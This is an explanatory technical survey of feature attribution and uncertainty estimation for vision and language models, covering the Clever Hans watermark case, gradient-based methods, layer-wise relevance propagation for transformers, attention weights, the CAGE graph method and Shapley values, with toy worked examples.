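# Feature attribution and uncertainty estimation in large vision and language models

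## What attribution and uncertainty estimates say about a model

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to a model's output. An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how reliable the output is. The two fields developed separately. *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability* (Seuss, 2021) argues for joining them because one shows how a model arrived at a decision and the other shows how reliable the decision is.

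### A classifier that found horses by a watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for twenty kinds of object. The classifiers were a deep neural network and an older Fisher vector model, which computes a statistical summary of a picture's local edges and textures that a linear classifier then uses. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. Average precision measures how well a model's scores rank the horse pictures above the rest.

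The researchers then computed an attribution for each model, giving every pixel a score. The deep network's high scores were on the horse and its rider, but on some pictures the Fisher vector model's were on a small copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark had a watermark like this. The pictures had been downloaded automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL competition overlooked the watermarks for many years.

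A heatmap like this is only a hypothesis about the model, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing pictures. When they cut the watermark out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified the picture as a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a sports car changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

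A confidence score would not have exposed this. Both models predicted "horse" with high confidence, and the score measures only how strongly the output favours that class, regardless of whether the animal or the watermark is responsible. Checking confidence against accuracy on the test pictures would not have helped much either, because those pictures had the same watermarks. But the attribution could not show how often the model would be wrong on new photographs.

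The general problem persists, although the Fisher vector model is obsolete and the deep network passed this particular test. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that predictions "right for the wrong reasons" are widespread in models trained without labels. Today's foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, rely on this kind of training. A feature like the watermark, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut.

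### How the models turn an input into scores

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A vision transformer similarly cuts a picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Some models take both text and pictures. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) covers one of these, LLaVA, which feeds visual tokens to a language model along with the words.

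These lists of numbers pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions. It assigns each position a set of weights over the positions that position can draw on (in a text generator, itself and the earlier ones), then takes the weighted sum of their contents. Each layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own weights.

Attention heads differ a great deal in what they track, so Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, warn against simply averaging attention weights, which people have often read as attributions. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football match report. One head in layer 19 puts high weight on the field-goal distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weight on seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

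The model's last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output, such as each class in a classifier. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which makes them look like probabilities. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) caution in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that they are not actual probabilities. A softmax value of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine in ten such answers are right. Researchers call this match between softmax values and accuracy calibration, and they have to check it separately.

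For a language model the classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. The model picks one, appends it to the input and runs again, so that writing an answer amounts to a chain of classifications over an input that grows by one token each time. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product over the steps:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

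### Feature, target and baseline

A feature is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a pixel, patch, token or phrase. (Researchers also use the word for a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between layers, but "internal feature" is a clearer name for that.) The target is the output number that the attribution explains, such as the logit for "horse". The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the target. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey additive methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Most of these methods aim to take the difference between the target at the actual input and the target at the baseline, and divide it among the features.

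A toy model makes these terms concrete. It scores the sentiment of a phrase that may contain the words "good" and "not":

$$f = 2g - 0.5n - 3ng$$

Here $g$ is 1 if "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, and $n$ is defined the same way for "not". The empty phrase scores 0, "good" scores 2, "not" scores −0.5 and "not good" scores −1.5. The last term of the formula is an interaction, which is nonzero only when both words are present. It makes the score for "not good" negative, even though "good" alone has a positive score.

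With the empty phrase as baseline, an attribution for "not good" divides −1.5 between the two words. There is more than one reasonable way to divide it, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is already present. Adding "good" to the empty phrase raises the score by 2, while adding it to "not" lowers the score by 1. If the baseline is instead "good", only "not" differs between the two inputs, so "not" gets the entire change of −3.5.

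The same problem arises in real models, with more baselines to choose from. Sarpong and Commey list an all-zero input, the average of the data, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the picture among the common ones, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. Most methods compute an association relative to the chosen baseline, and interpreting it as the effect of changing a feature requires further assumptions that studies rarely state. This is a good reason to follow up a heatmap by editing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

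*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people. The watermark heatmap was faithful, as far as the edits could show, but most people would have found it implausible. A heatmap with high scores on the horse's head would have been more convincing but wrong about the model. The same paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

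### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to grade an estimate

Most of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input or the data, such as a photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a horse or a cow. A better model would not remove it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context or training data improves on a prediction of 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a model trained only on horses and cows is given a sharp photograph of a camel. It is usually defined as uncertainty that more data or a better model can reduce, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) also uses this definition.

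The border is not always this firm. Suppose we imitate the toy model with a simpler one that can only add a fixed score for "good" to a fixed score for "not". The simpler model will never reproduce all four outputs, however many phrases it trains on. Some researchers call this kind of error aleatoric because no model in that class can reduce it, while others do not, because a richer class of models would. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes the disagreement.

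*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some lack of knowledge remains no matter how much data is collected from the same source. If every horse picture in a benchmark carried the watermark and no other picture did, ten thousand more such pictures would not show whether the label goes with the horse or the watermark, but one picture of an unmarked horse from another source would. An uncertainty estimate labelled "epistemic" therefore may not shrink when more of the same data is collected.

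Researchers often grade an uncertainty estimate by whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, if a model gives three wrong answers with uncertainties of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two right answers with 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every uncertainty would leave the AUROC unchanged because it depends only on their order, so it does not measure whether the values themselves are about right.

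### Choosing a target and features for generated text

The choices were easy for the horse classifier because the target was one class score and the features were the pixels of one photograph. But a language model's answer has many tokens, each with its own probabilities, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses a translation to show that an attribution depends on which tokens can receive a score. The prompt asks for "The dog is black" in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". If every preceding token can receive a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive a score, the credit goes to "black". Neither attribution is mistaken, but they answer different questions. Nguyen therefore asks analysts to state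 which number they attribute, what they hold fixed, which part of the output they explain, how the model generates it, and which features may receive a score.

The effect is large enough to mislead. Nguyen applied one gradient-based attribution method to a model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question only 25%. Another 10% went to the system prompt, and the remaining 36% to formatting tokens that carry no content. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could easily conclude from such a map that the source document had nothing to do with it. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The map shows what helped to predict the next token, but the investigator needs to know which part of the document led to the false statement. Barring the generated tokens from receiving scores also changed the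 order of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. The answers were at most 16 tokens long and came from a single model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to long answers.

Even for a single output token, an analyst can choose to attribute the logit, the probability or the log-probability. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings for the logit and the log-probability correlated at only 0.57. They differ because a token's probability depends on the logits of all the competing tokens as well as its own. A prompt word that raised every logit by the same amount would count towards the logit of "noir" but would not change its probability.

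The usual way to reduce a whole answer to one number is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does. The sum is convenient, but it combines everything in the answer. If one date in a paragraph is wrong, the date's log-probability is a better attribution target than the whole paragraph's.

The user of an attribution method must also choose the features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let them be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, depending on the task. For a question about a long report, sentence scores can serve as citations that a reader can check, unlike thousands of token scores. For an answer based on ten search results, the natural feature may be a whole document. If a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it responds, the features can be sentences of that reasoning. The score of a merged feature can differ from the sum of its parts'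 scores. In the toy model, "good" alone scores 2 and "not" alone scores −0.5, which adds up to 1.5, but "not good" treated as one feature scores −1.5.

### Three questions about one output

One can combine attribution and uncertainty estimates to study which features drive a model's prediction, which features drive its uncertainty, or how certain the attribution itself is.

Ordinary attribution identifies what drives a model's prediction, while uncertainty attribution takes a measure of the model's uncertainty as its target and identifies what drives that. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, show both on the same language model. With the logit of a chosen word as the target, they traced the prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South". They also gave the model a series of numbers to continue and, with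 its confidence as the target, looked for the earlier numbers that affected how spread out its forecast was. In a chaotic but patterned series, these numbers lay in stretches that resembled the most recent one.

Even in the toy model, the word that decides the label differs from the word whose removal changes the confidence most. Suppose a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, converts the score into the probability that the phrase is positive. The model then labels "not good" negative with 82% confidence. Removing "not" flips the label to positive and raises the confidence slightly, to 88%. Removing "good" leaves the label negative but lowers the confidence to 62%.

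Explanation uncertainty is uncertainty about the attribution scores themselves, which could vary or be wrong. Part of it comes from the attribution method. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input, can rank the features differently from one run to the next. Another part comes from the model being explained, since slightly different weights may give similar predictions for different reasons.

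Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, measured this second part by repeatedly switching off random parts of a network and computing a fresh attribution each time. They then kept the 5th percentile of each pixel's scores, so that a pixel counted as relevant only if at least 95% of the attributions marked it as relevant. For a picture of a castle, the ordinary attribution also highlighted a lamppost, but this cautious version did not. However, if a network had learned to identify horses by the watermark, and nearly every altered copy still did so, the cautious version would keep that shortcut, even though the watermark is the wrong reason to answer "horse".

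## Attribution from gradients and relevance propagation

### The gradient and the gradient times the input

A gradient gives the slope of an output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Neural networks are trained with gradients, so the software for computing them already exists. It runs the network forwards to get the output, then works backwards through the layers using the chain rule. In training, the backward pass starts from the error and ends at the model's weights. For attribution, it starts from the target, such as the logit for "horse", and continues to the pixels, giving a slope for every pixel in one pass. Liu and colleagues trace this use of gradients to class saliency maps for image classifiers.

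A token enters a language model as an embedding vector, so its gradient is also a vector, with one slope for each embedding dimension. Liu and colleagues score the token by the Euclidean norm of this gradient. The score is proportional to the largest change in the target that a tiny shift of fixed size in the embedding could cause. It is never negative, so it does not indicate whether the token counts for or against the output.

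For "not good", the slopes of the toy model are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial g} = 2 - 3n = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial n} = -0.5 - 3g = -3.5$$

These numbers are accurate for tiny changes, but not for the whole difference between the phrase and the baseline. They are especially misleading where the output is flat. If the target is the probability $p$ of one of two classes, its gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. At 99.9% confidence this factor is about 0.001, so every feature looks unimportant when the evidence is strongest. Using a logit as the target avoids this, although layers inside the network can still be flat.

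Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input. For a token, it sums these products over the embedding. Both inputs are 1 in the toy model, so the scores equal the slopes, −1 and −3.5. They add up to −4.5, but the output is −1.5. The excess of −3 is the interaction term, which the method counts twice because both slopes contain it in full. In a linear model, the scores would add up exactly to the output. Transformers multiply activations together in every attention step, so this double counting is hard to avoid.

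Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, whatever its gradient. If black pixels have the value 0, the method cannot assign a nonzero score to the body of a black horse.

In deep networks, the gradients can also change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, which makes the heatmap noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. But *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients solved the problem in its experiments on large transformers.

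### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. For a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy model, a point that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the empty phrase to "not good" has $g = n = \alpha$. The slopes there are $2 - 3\alpha$ for "good" and $-0.5 - 3\alpha$ for "not". Their averages over the path are 0.5 and −2, which add up to the output of −1.5. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, because the small changes along the path add up to the whole change.

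Software approximates the integral from a limited number of points, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) used 20 steps, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used 16. On the toy model, 20 steps with slopes taken at the end of each step would give 0.425 and −2.075, which sum to −1.65, an error of 0.15. Users can run this check on any model, and a large error means they need more steps.

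Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help choose one. With a black image as the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so the black horse again receives no attribution. A white baseline would fix this but give no attribution to a white horse. Text has no obvious neutral input either. Walker and Ewetz use the end-of-sequence token's embedding as the baseline, and Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible baseline.

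Expected Gradients draws many baselines from the training data and averages the resulting scores, so that the attribution doesn't rely on a single baseline. One can estimate this average by repeatedly drawing a random baseline and a random point on the path from it to the input, and computing one gradient there each time. Apart from sampling error, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baselines.

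Suppose the toy model's training data contains the empty phrase, "good", "not" and "not good" in equal numbers. Their average output is 0, so the scores for "not good" must still add up to −1.5. Expected Gradients gives −0.125 to "good" and −1.375 to "not". The score for "good" was positive when the baseline was the empty phrase, but is now slightly negative because the comparison is with a typical phrase. The scores therefore depend on the data. If the baselines were all training pictures of horses, and every one had the watermark, the watermark would tend to get little credit.

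The path is another weakness, especially for text. The midpoint between two token embeddings usually matches no word, so the method averages slopes at points the model was not trained on. This is less of a problem for images, because the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dimmed photograph, which is still a plausible picture. Sarpong and Commey mention other paths that pass through differently blurred versions of a picture.

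*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several attributions with the change in the logit when one token is masked at a time. The tests used BERT, an older transformer for text classification, on two sets of film reviews. The average correlation for Integrated Gradients was −0.05 on SST, a set of short excerpts, and 0.00 on the longer reviews of IMDB. Some disagreement is expected because masking one word at a time, like gradient times input, counts interactions twice. Both methods give −1 and −3.5 on the toy model. Still, a correlation near zero means that the scores did not indicate which words would change the model's output when masked.

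### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also works backwards from the output, but it passes on shares of the output instead of slopes. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), researchers first designed it to score the pixels in image classifiers. The target starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the relevance reaches the input. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

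$$\sum_i R_i^{(\text{input})} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = f(x)$$

For a linear layer the usual choice is the epsilon rule. If neuron $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\,R_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a small number with the same sign as the sum. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive about 6 and 2. The small number matters when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.9 add up to only 0.1, so without it a relevance of 1 would become 30 and −29. Setting $\varepsilon_j$ to 0.1 halves these scores to 15 and −14.5, at the price of losing half the relevance.

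A layer that acts on each number separately, such as one that replaces negative activations with zero, passes its relevance back unchanged. Sarpong and Commey note that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input on networks built only from such layers and linear layers without constant terms. LRP and gradient times input differ in transformers because LRP allows a different rule for each operation.

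### New rules for transformers

The epsilon rule covers a product of an activation and a fixed weight, but it does not specify how to share relevance between two factors that both depend on the input. Attention multiplies such factors twice. The model first multiplies a query vector from the position it is updating by a key vector from each position it can draw on, and softmax turns the results into attention weights. It then multiplies each weight by a value vector, which holds the content from that position, and adds up the products.

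Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It centres a list of activations and divides it by its spread, so doubling the list leaves the result unchanged. Gradient times input therefore gives the list scores that add up to zero, however much relevance arrived from the layer above. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the two places where gradient times input breaks conservation. It proposes treating the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants during the backward pass, which makes both operations linear so that the ordinary rule applies. You et al. call this method CP-LRP.

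The toy model's output is the sum of 2, −0.5 and the interaction of −3. If "not" acts as an attention weight in the interaction, CP-LRP treats it as a constant and assigns the entire −3 to "good". The scores are then −1 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". They add up to the output of −1.5, but "not" gets no credit for reversing the meaning of "good".

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. In the toy model, each word gets −1.5 from the interaction, so the totals are 0.5 and −2. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here with the empty phrase as the baseline, but AttnLRP needs only one backward pass. In a transformer, half of the relevance goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, and the latter half must then be propagated through softmax to the queries and keys.

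Softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. With four positions and no evidence for any of them, each gets a weight of 0.25, and no input can take credit for that. Achtibat and colleagues treat this constant part as a bias that absorbs relevance. If $x_i$ is an input of the softmax, $s_i$ the matching output and $R_j$ the relevance that arrives at output $j$, their rule is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

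Suppose two positions have raw attention scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the larger weight, only 0.24 continues to its raw score, and the bias absorbs the other 0.76. The inputs' relevance scores therefore need not add up to the output unless the biases are included. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because most of the rules that enforce strict conservation can become numerically unstable. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same softmax rule from gradient times input. It also shows that all of AttnLRP can be run as gradient times input after changing how the backward pass treats the non-linear layers.

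Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. Only the vision transformers needed a further rule to suppress noise. The method also scores the neurons inside the model. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the researchers used it to find a neuron associated with cold. They changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" by switching that neuron off and activating one associated with dry places.

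### Where relevance propagation breaks

You et al. show that AttnLRP can give different scores for two programs that compute the same function. For example, $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the program computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP splits the 24 equally between $x_1 x_2$ and $x_3$, then splits the 12 for $x_1 x_2$ equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the program computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8 in both cases, because gradients depend only on the function.

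The researchers saw the same effect in a small attention network without softmax, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits. Changing the order of the multiplications left the outputs the same, but the AttnLRP scores from the two orders correlated at only 0.79. Real transformers have a softmax between the two products, which prevents this simple regrouping, so it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice.

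You et al. also question whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. On SST, CP-LRP scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of masking each token, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP scores. The researchers attribute the gap to the softmax rule, which extrapolates from the slope at one point. When several raw attention scores are large and nearly equal, that slope poorly predicts the effect of removing one of the tokens. Stopping relevance at the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers.

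However, the evidence for CP-LRP over AttnLRP is mixed. On IMDB the correlations were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. In a separate test that masked tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB. These results all come from BERT and toy networks, so it is still unclear which method is better for current language models.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) extends AttnLRP to account for token position, to which AttnLRP gives no relevance. A transformer needs the order of its tokens as extra information, and some models provide it by adding a position vector to each embedding. If an attribution keeps only the word's share of the relevance of that sum, the position vector's share is lost and conservation fails. Their method, PA-LRP, collects the position's share separately and adds it to the token's score. For models that insert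 position at every layer, such as LLaMA 3, it does this layer by layer. They report large improvements over AttnLRP for both text and images. But the final scores include only positive relevance, so they don't show evidence against the output.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the work of implementing the propagation rules separately for every new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the elementary operations that the software records for computing gradients. When a rule needs an activation that is not yet available, the program postpones that step until it has recovered the value. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP-style rules to models that take both images and text, and passes relevance through normalisation layers unchanged.

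### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights are available after a single forward pass, but they show only how much of each position's content enters the weighted sum. A weight of 0.6 on "black" therefore doesn't establish that the model wrote "noir" because of "black". The weight can be large without affecting the answer if the value vector at that position is close to zero or later layers don't use it. After a few layers, a position also contains information from many other tokens, so a high weight on the position of "black" may not reflect the word itself.

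Achtibat and colleagues add that attention weights are not specific to a class, so at a given step they are the same whether one is explaining "noir" or "blanc". The weights also leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and where researchers have located some of the factual knowledge of language models.

The dispute over attention goes back to Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which found that attention weights often disagreed with gradient-based scores and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. For example, if two positions have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other does not change the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the existence of other weights with the same output does not show that the model's own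 weights are uninformative, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. You et al. summarise the reply as clarifying when attention weights can be informative.

Attention weights describe a real step in the computation, but that step is only part of how the input affects the output. Attention rollout is meant to cover more of the computation by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, but it still leaves out the value vectors and the target. In the BERT experiments of You and colleagues, the correlation between rollout scores and the effect of masking a token was only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB.

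Gradient-weighted attention adds the missing information about the target. Zhao and colleagues developed Grad-ECLIP for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and Huang and Chan adapted it to text generators as Grad-ELLM. For a given layer, let $\lambda_i$ be the weight on token $i$, $v_{ic}$ the number in channel $c$ of its value vector, and $w_c$ the gradient of the target logit with respect to channel $c$ of the attention output. The token's score is

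$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Suppose two channels have gradients of 2 and −1. A token with a weight of 0.9 and the value vector (0, 1) contributes −0.9, so its score is 0. A token with a weight of 0.1 and the value vector (1, 0) contributes 0.2 and gets the higher score. Grad-ELLM then adds the scores over the selected layers.

The model's softmax weights often concentrate on a few tokens, so Huang and Chan replace them with query-key similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This spreads the scores over more tokens, but the scores no longer measure exactly what each token added to the attention output. Taking the maximum in the formula also discards evidence against the answer.

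Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with seven other methods and a random baseline on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models when they measured how much the output changed after removing high-scoring words. On one model it scored 0.520, barely ahead of the 0.517 for DeepLIFT, a backward method that compares activations with their values at a baseline. When they kept the high-scoring words instead, gradient times input did better than Grad-ELLM on both models.

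The methods differ a good deal in cost. The table gives the number of passes for one output token.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What the scores add up to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | No fixed total | Measures only tiny changes |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | No fixed total in general | Counts interactions more than once |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 per step | 1 per step | Output minus baseline output | Depends on the baseline and path |
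| Expected Gradients | 1 per sample | 1 per sample | Output minus average baseline output | Depends on the reference data; sampling noise |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1, with some extra arithmetic | Output, if biases count | Depends on the order of multiplications |
| Raw attention | 1 | 0 | 1 for each head and position | Same for every target |
| Grad-ELLM | 1 | 1 | No fixed total | Discards evidence against the output |

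### Following influence through generated text

A 200-token answer needs 200 attributions if each token is a separate target. Huang and Chan warn that noise can accumulate over these steps. The usual way to combine the attributions is to discard the scores of generated tokens and sum the remaining scores for each prompt token. This excludes attribution to the model's own output, which Nguyen found to be large, but it also loses information.

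Suppose a model is given a prompt in which Ana has three boxes of four apples and eats two apples. The model first writes that there are 12 apples, then that 10 are left. The "10" depends on the boxes mainly through the "12". But the "12" re-enters the model as a fixed token, so the backward pass from "10" stops at the embedding of "12" and does not continue from there to the words that produced it. Discarding the score of "12" may therefore make the text about the boxes appear irrelevant.

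Walker and Ewetz address this with CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. CAGE first applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token, with all earlier tokens as features. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated token's scores add up to 1. The result is a graph in which each link shows how much of a token's influence came from an earlier one. If the matrix $A$ holds these shares, the total influence over all routes is

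$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on.

Suppose the features are sentences, and the final answer about the apples draws 0.7 of its influence from the model's first step and 0.3 from the prompt sentence about eating. The first step draws 0.9 of its influence from the sentence about the boxes and 0.1 from the one about eating. The sentence about the boxes then receives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, whereas the usual method would give it nothing, and the sentence about eating receives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

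To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. They used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two datasets, MorehopQA, which contains questions that take several steps to answer, and Facts, in which the model has to repeat some of the statements in a list. CAGE did better than the usual method in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On arithmetic problems, it again did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

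The 40 comparisons come from five attribution methods, two models, two datasets and two closely related measures, so they are far from independent. Some of the margins are very small, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The consistency of the results is still good evidence that the intermediate text has influence that the usual method misses.

The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract refers to a separate test on the arithmetic problems, in which Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences and measured how many of the original sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved on the usual method in 17 of 20 cases. However, this measure assumes that the model relies equally on every sentence a person would consider necessary, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, CAGE did slightly worse on both 8-billion-parameter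 models.

Dropping negative scores is the most questionable step. If the toy model's target is the negative label, with a score of $-f$, Integrated Gradients gives −0.5 to "good" and 2 to "not". CAGE would turn these into 0 and 1, removing the evidence against the label. Walker and Ewetz found that when they kept the negative scores and left out the rescaling, some values exploded and others canceled out as they passed through the graph.

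CAGE also requires all the computation of the attribution method it builds on. For a 200-token answer, the plain gradient takes 200 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 20 steps takes 4,000. The matrix calculation adds little to this, and once the graph exists, a user can explain any other part of the answer without running the model again.

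## Attribution by removing parts of the input

Gradients and relevance propagation need access to a model's internals. A simpler approach is to remove part of the input, run the model again and see how much the target changes. This needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. But the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are still present, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

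### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time, and is also called occlusion when the features are parts of an image. It takes one run per feature, plus one for the complete input. In the toy model, removing "good" from "not good" changes the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so "good" gets −1. Removing "not" changes the score to 2, so "not" gets −3.5. These scores match those from gradient times input, and both methods count the interaction twice.

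Leave-one-out can also miss features that matter. If a prompt states the same fact in two sentences, the model can still use the other sentence when either is removed. Both sentences may then score zero, even though the answer came from them.

Shapley values avoid this by measuring each feature's contribution in many contexts. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the target when only the features in the set $S$ are present. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

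$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so the formula averages the feature's contribution over every order.

The toy phrase has only two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 2 and "not" then subtracts 3.5. If "not" comes first, it subtracts 0.5 and "good" then subtracts 1. The averages are 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", which add up to −1.5.

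The sign for "good" flips because leave-one-out measures its effect only when "not" is present, while Shapley values average that effect with the effect when "not" is absent, where "good" adds 2. Someone who wants to know what would happen if they deleted "good" needs the −1. Someone who wants to divide the score of −1.5 between the two words can use the 0.5, but adding or removing "good" never changes the score by that amount.

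Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that always contribute equally, and the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires each feature's score for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its scores for the two models.

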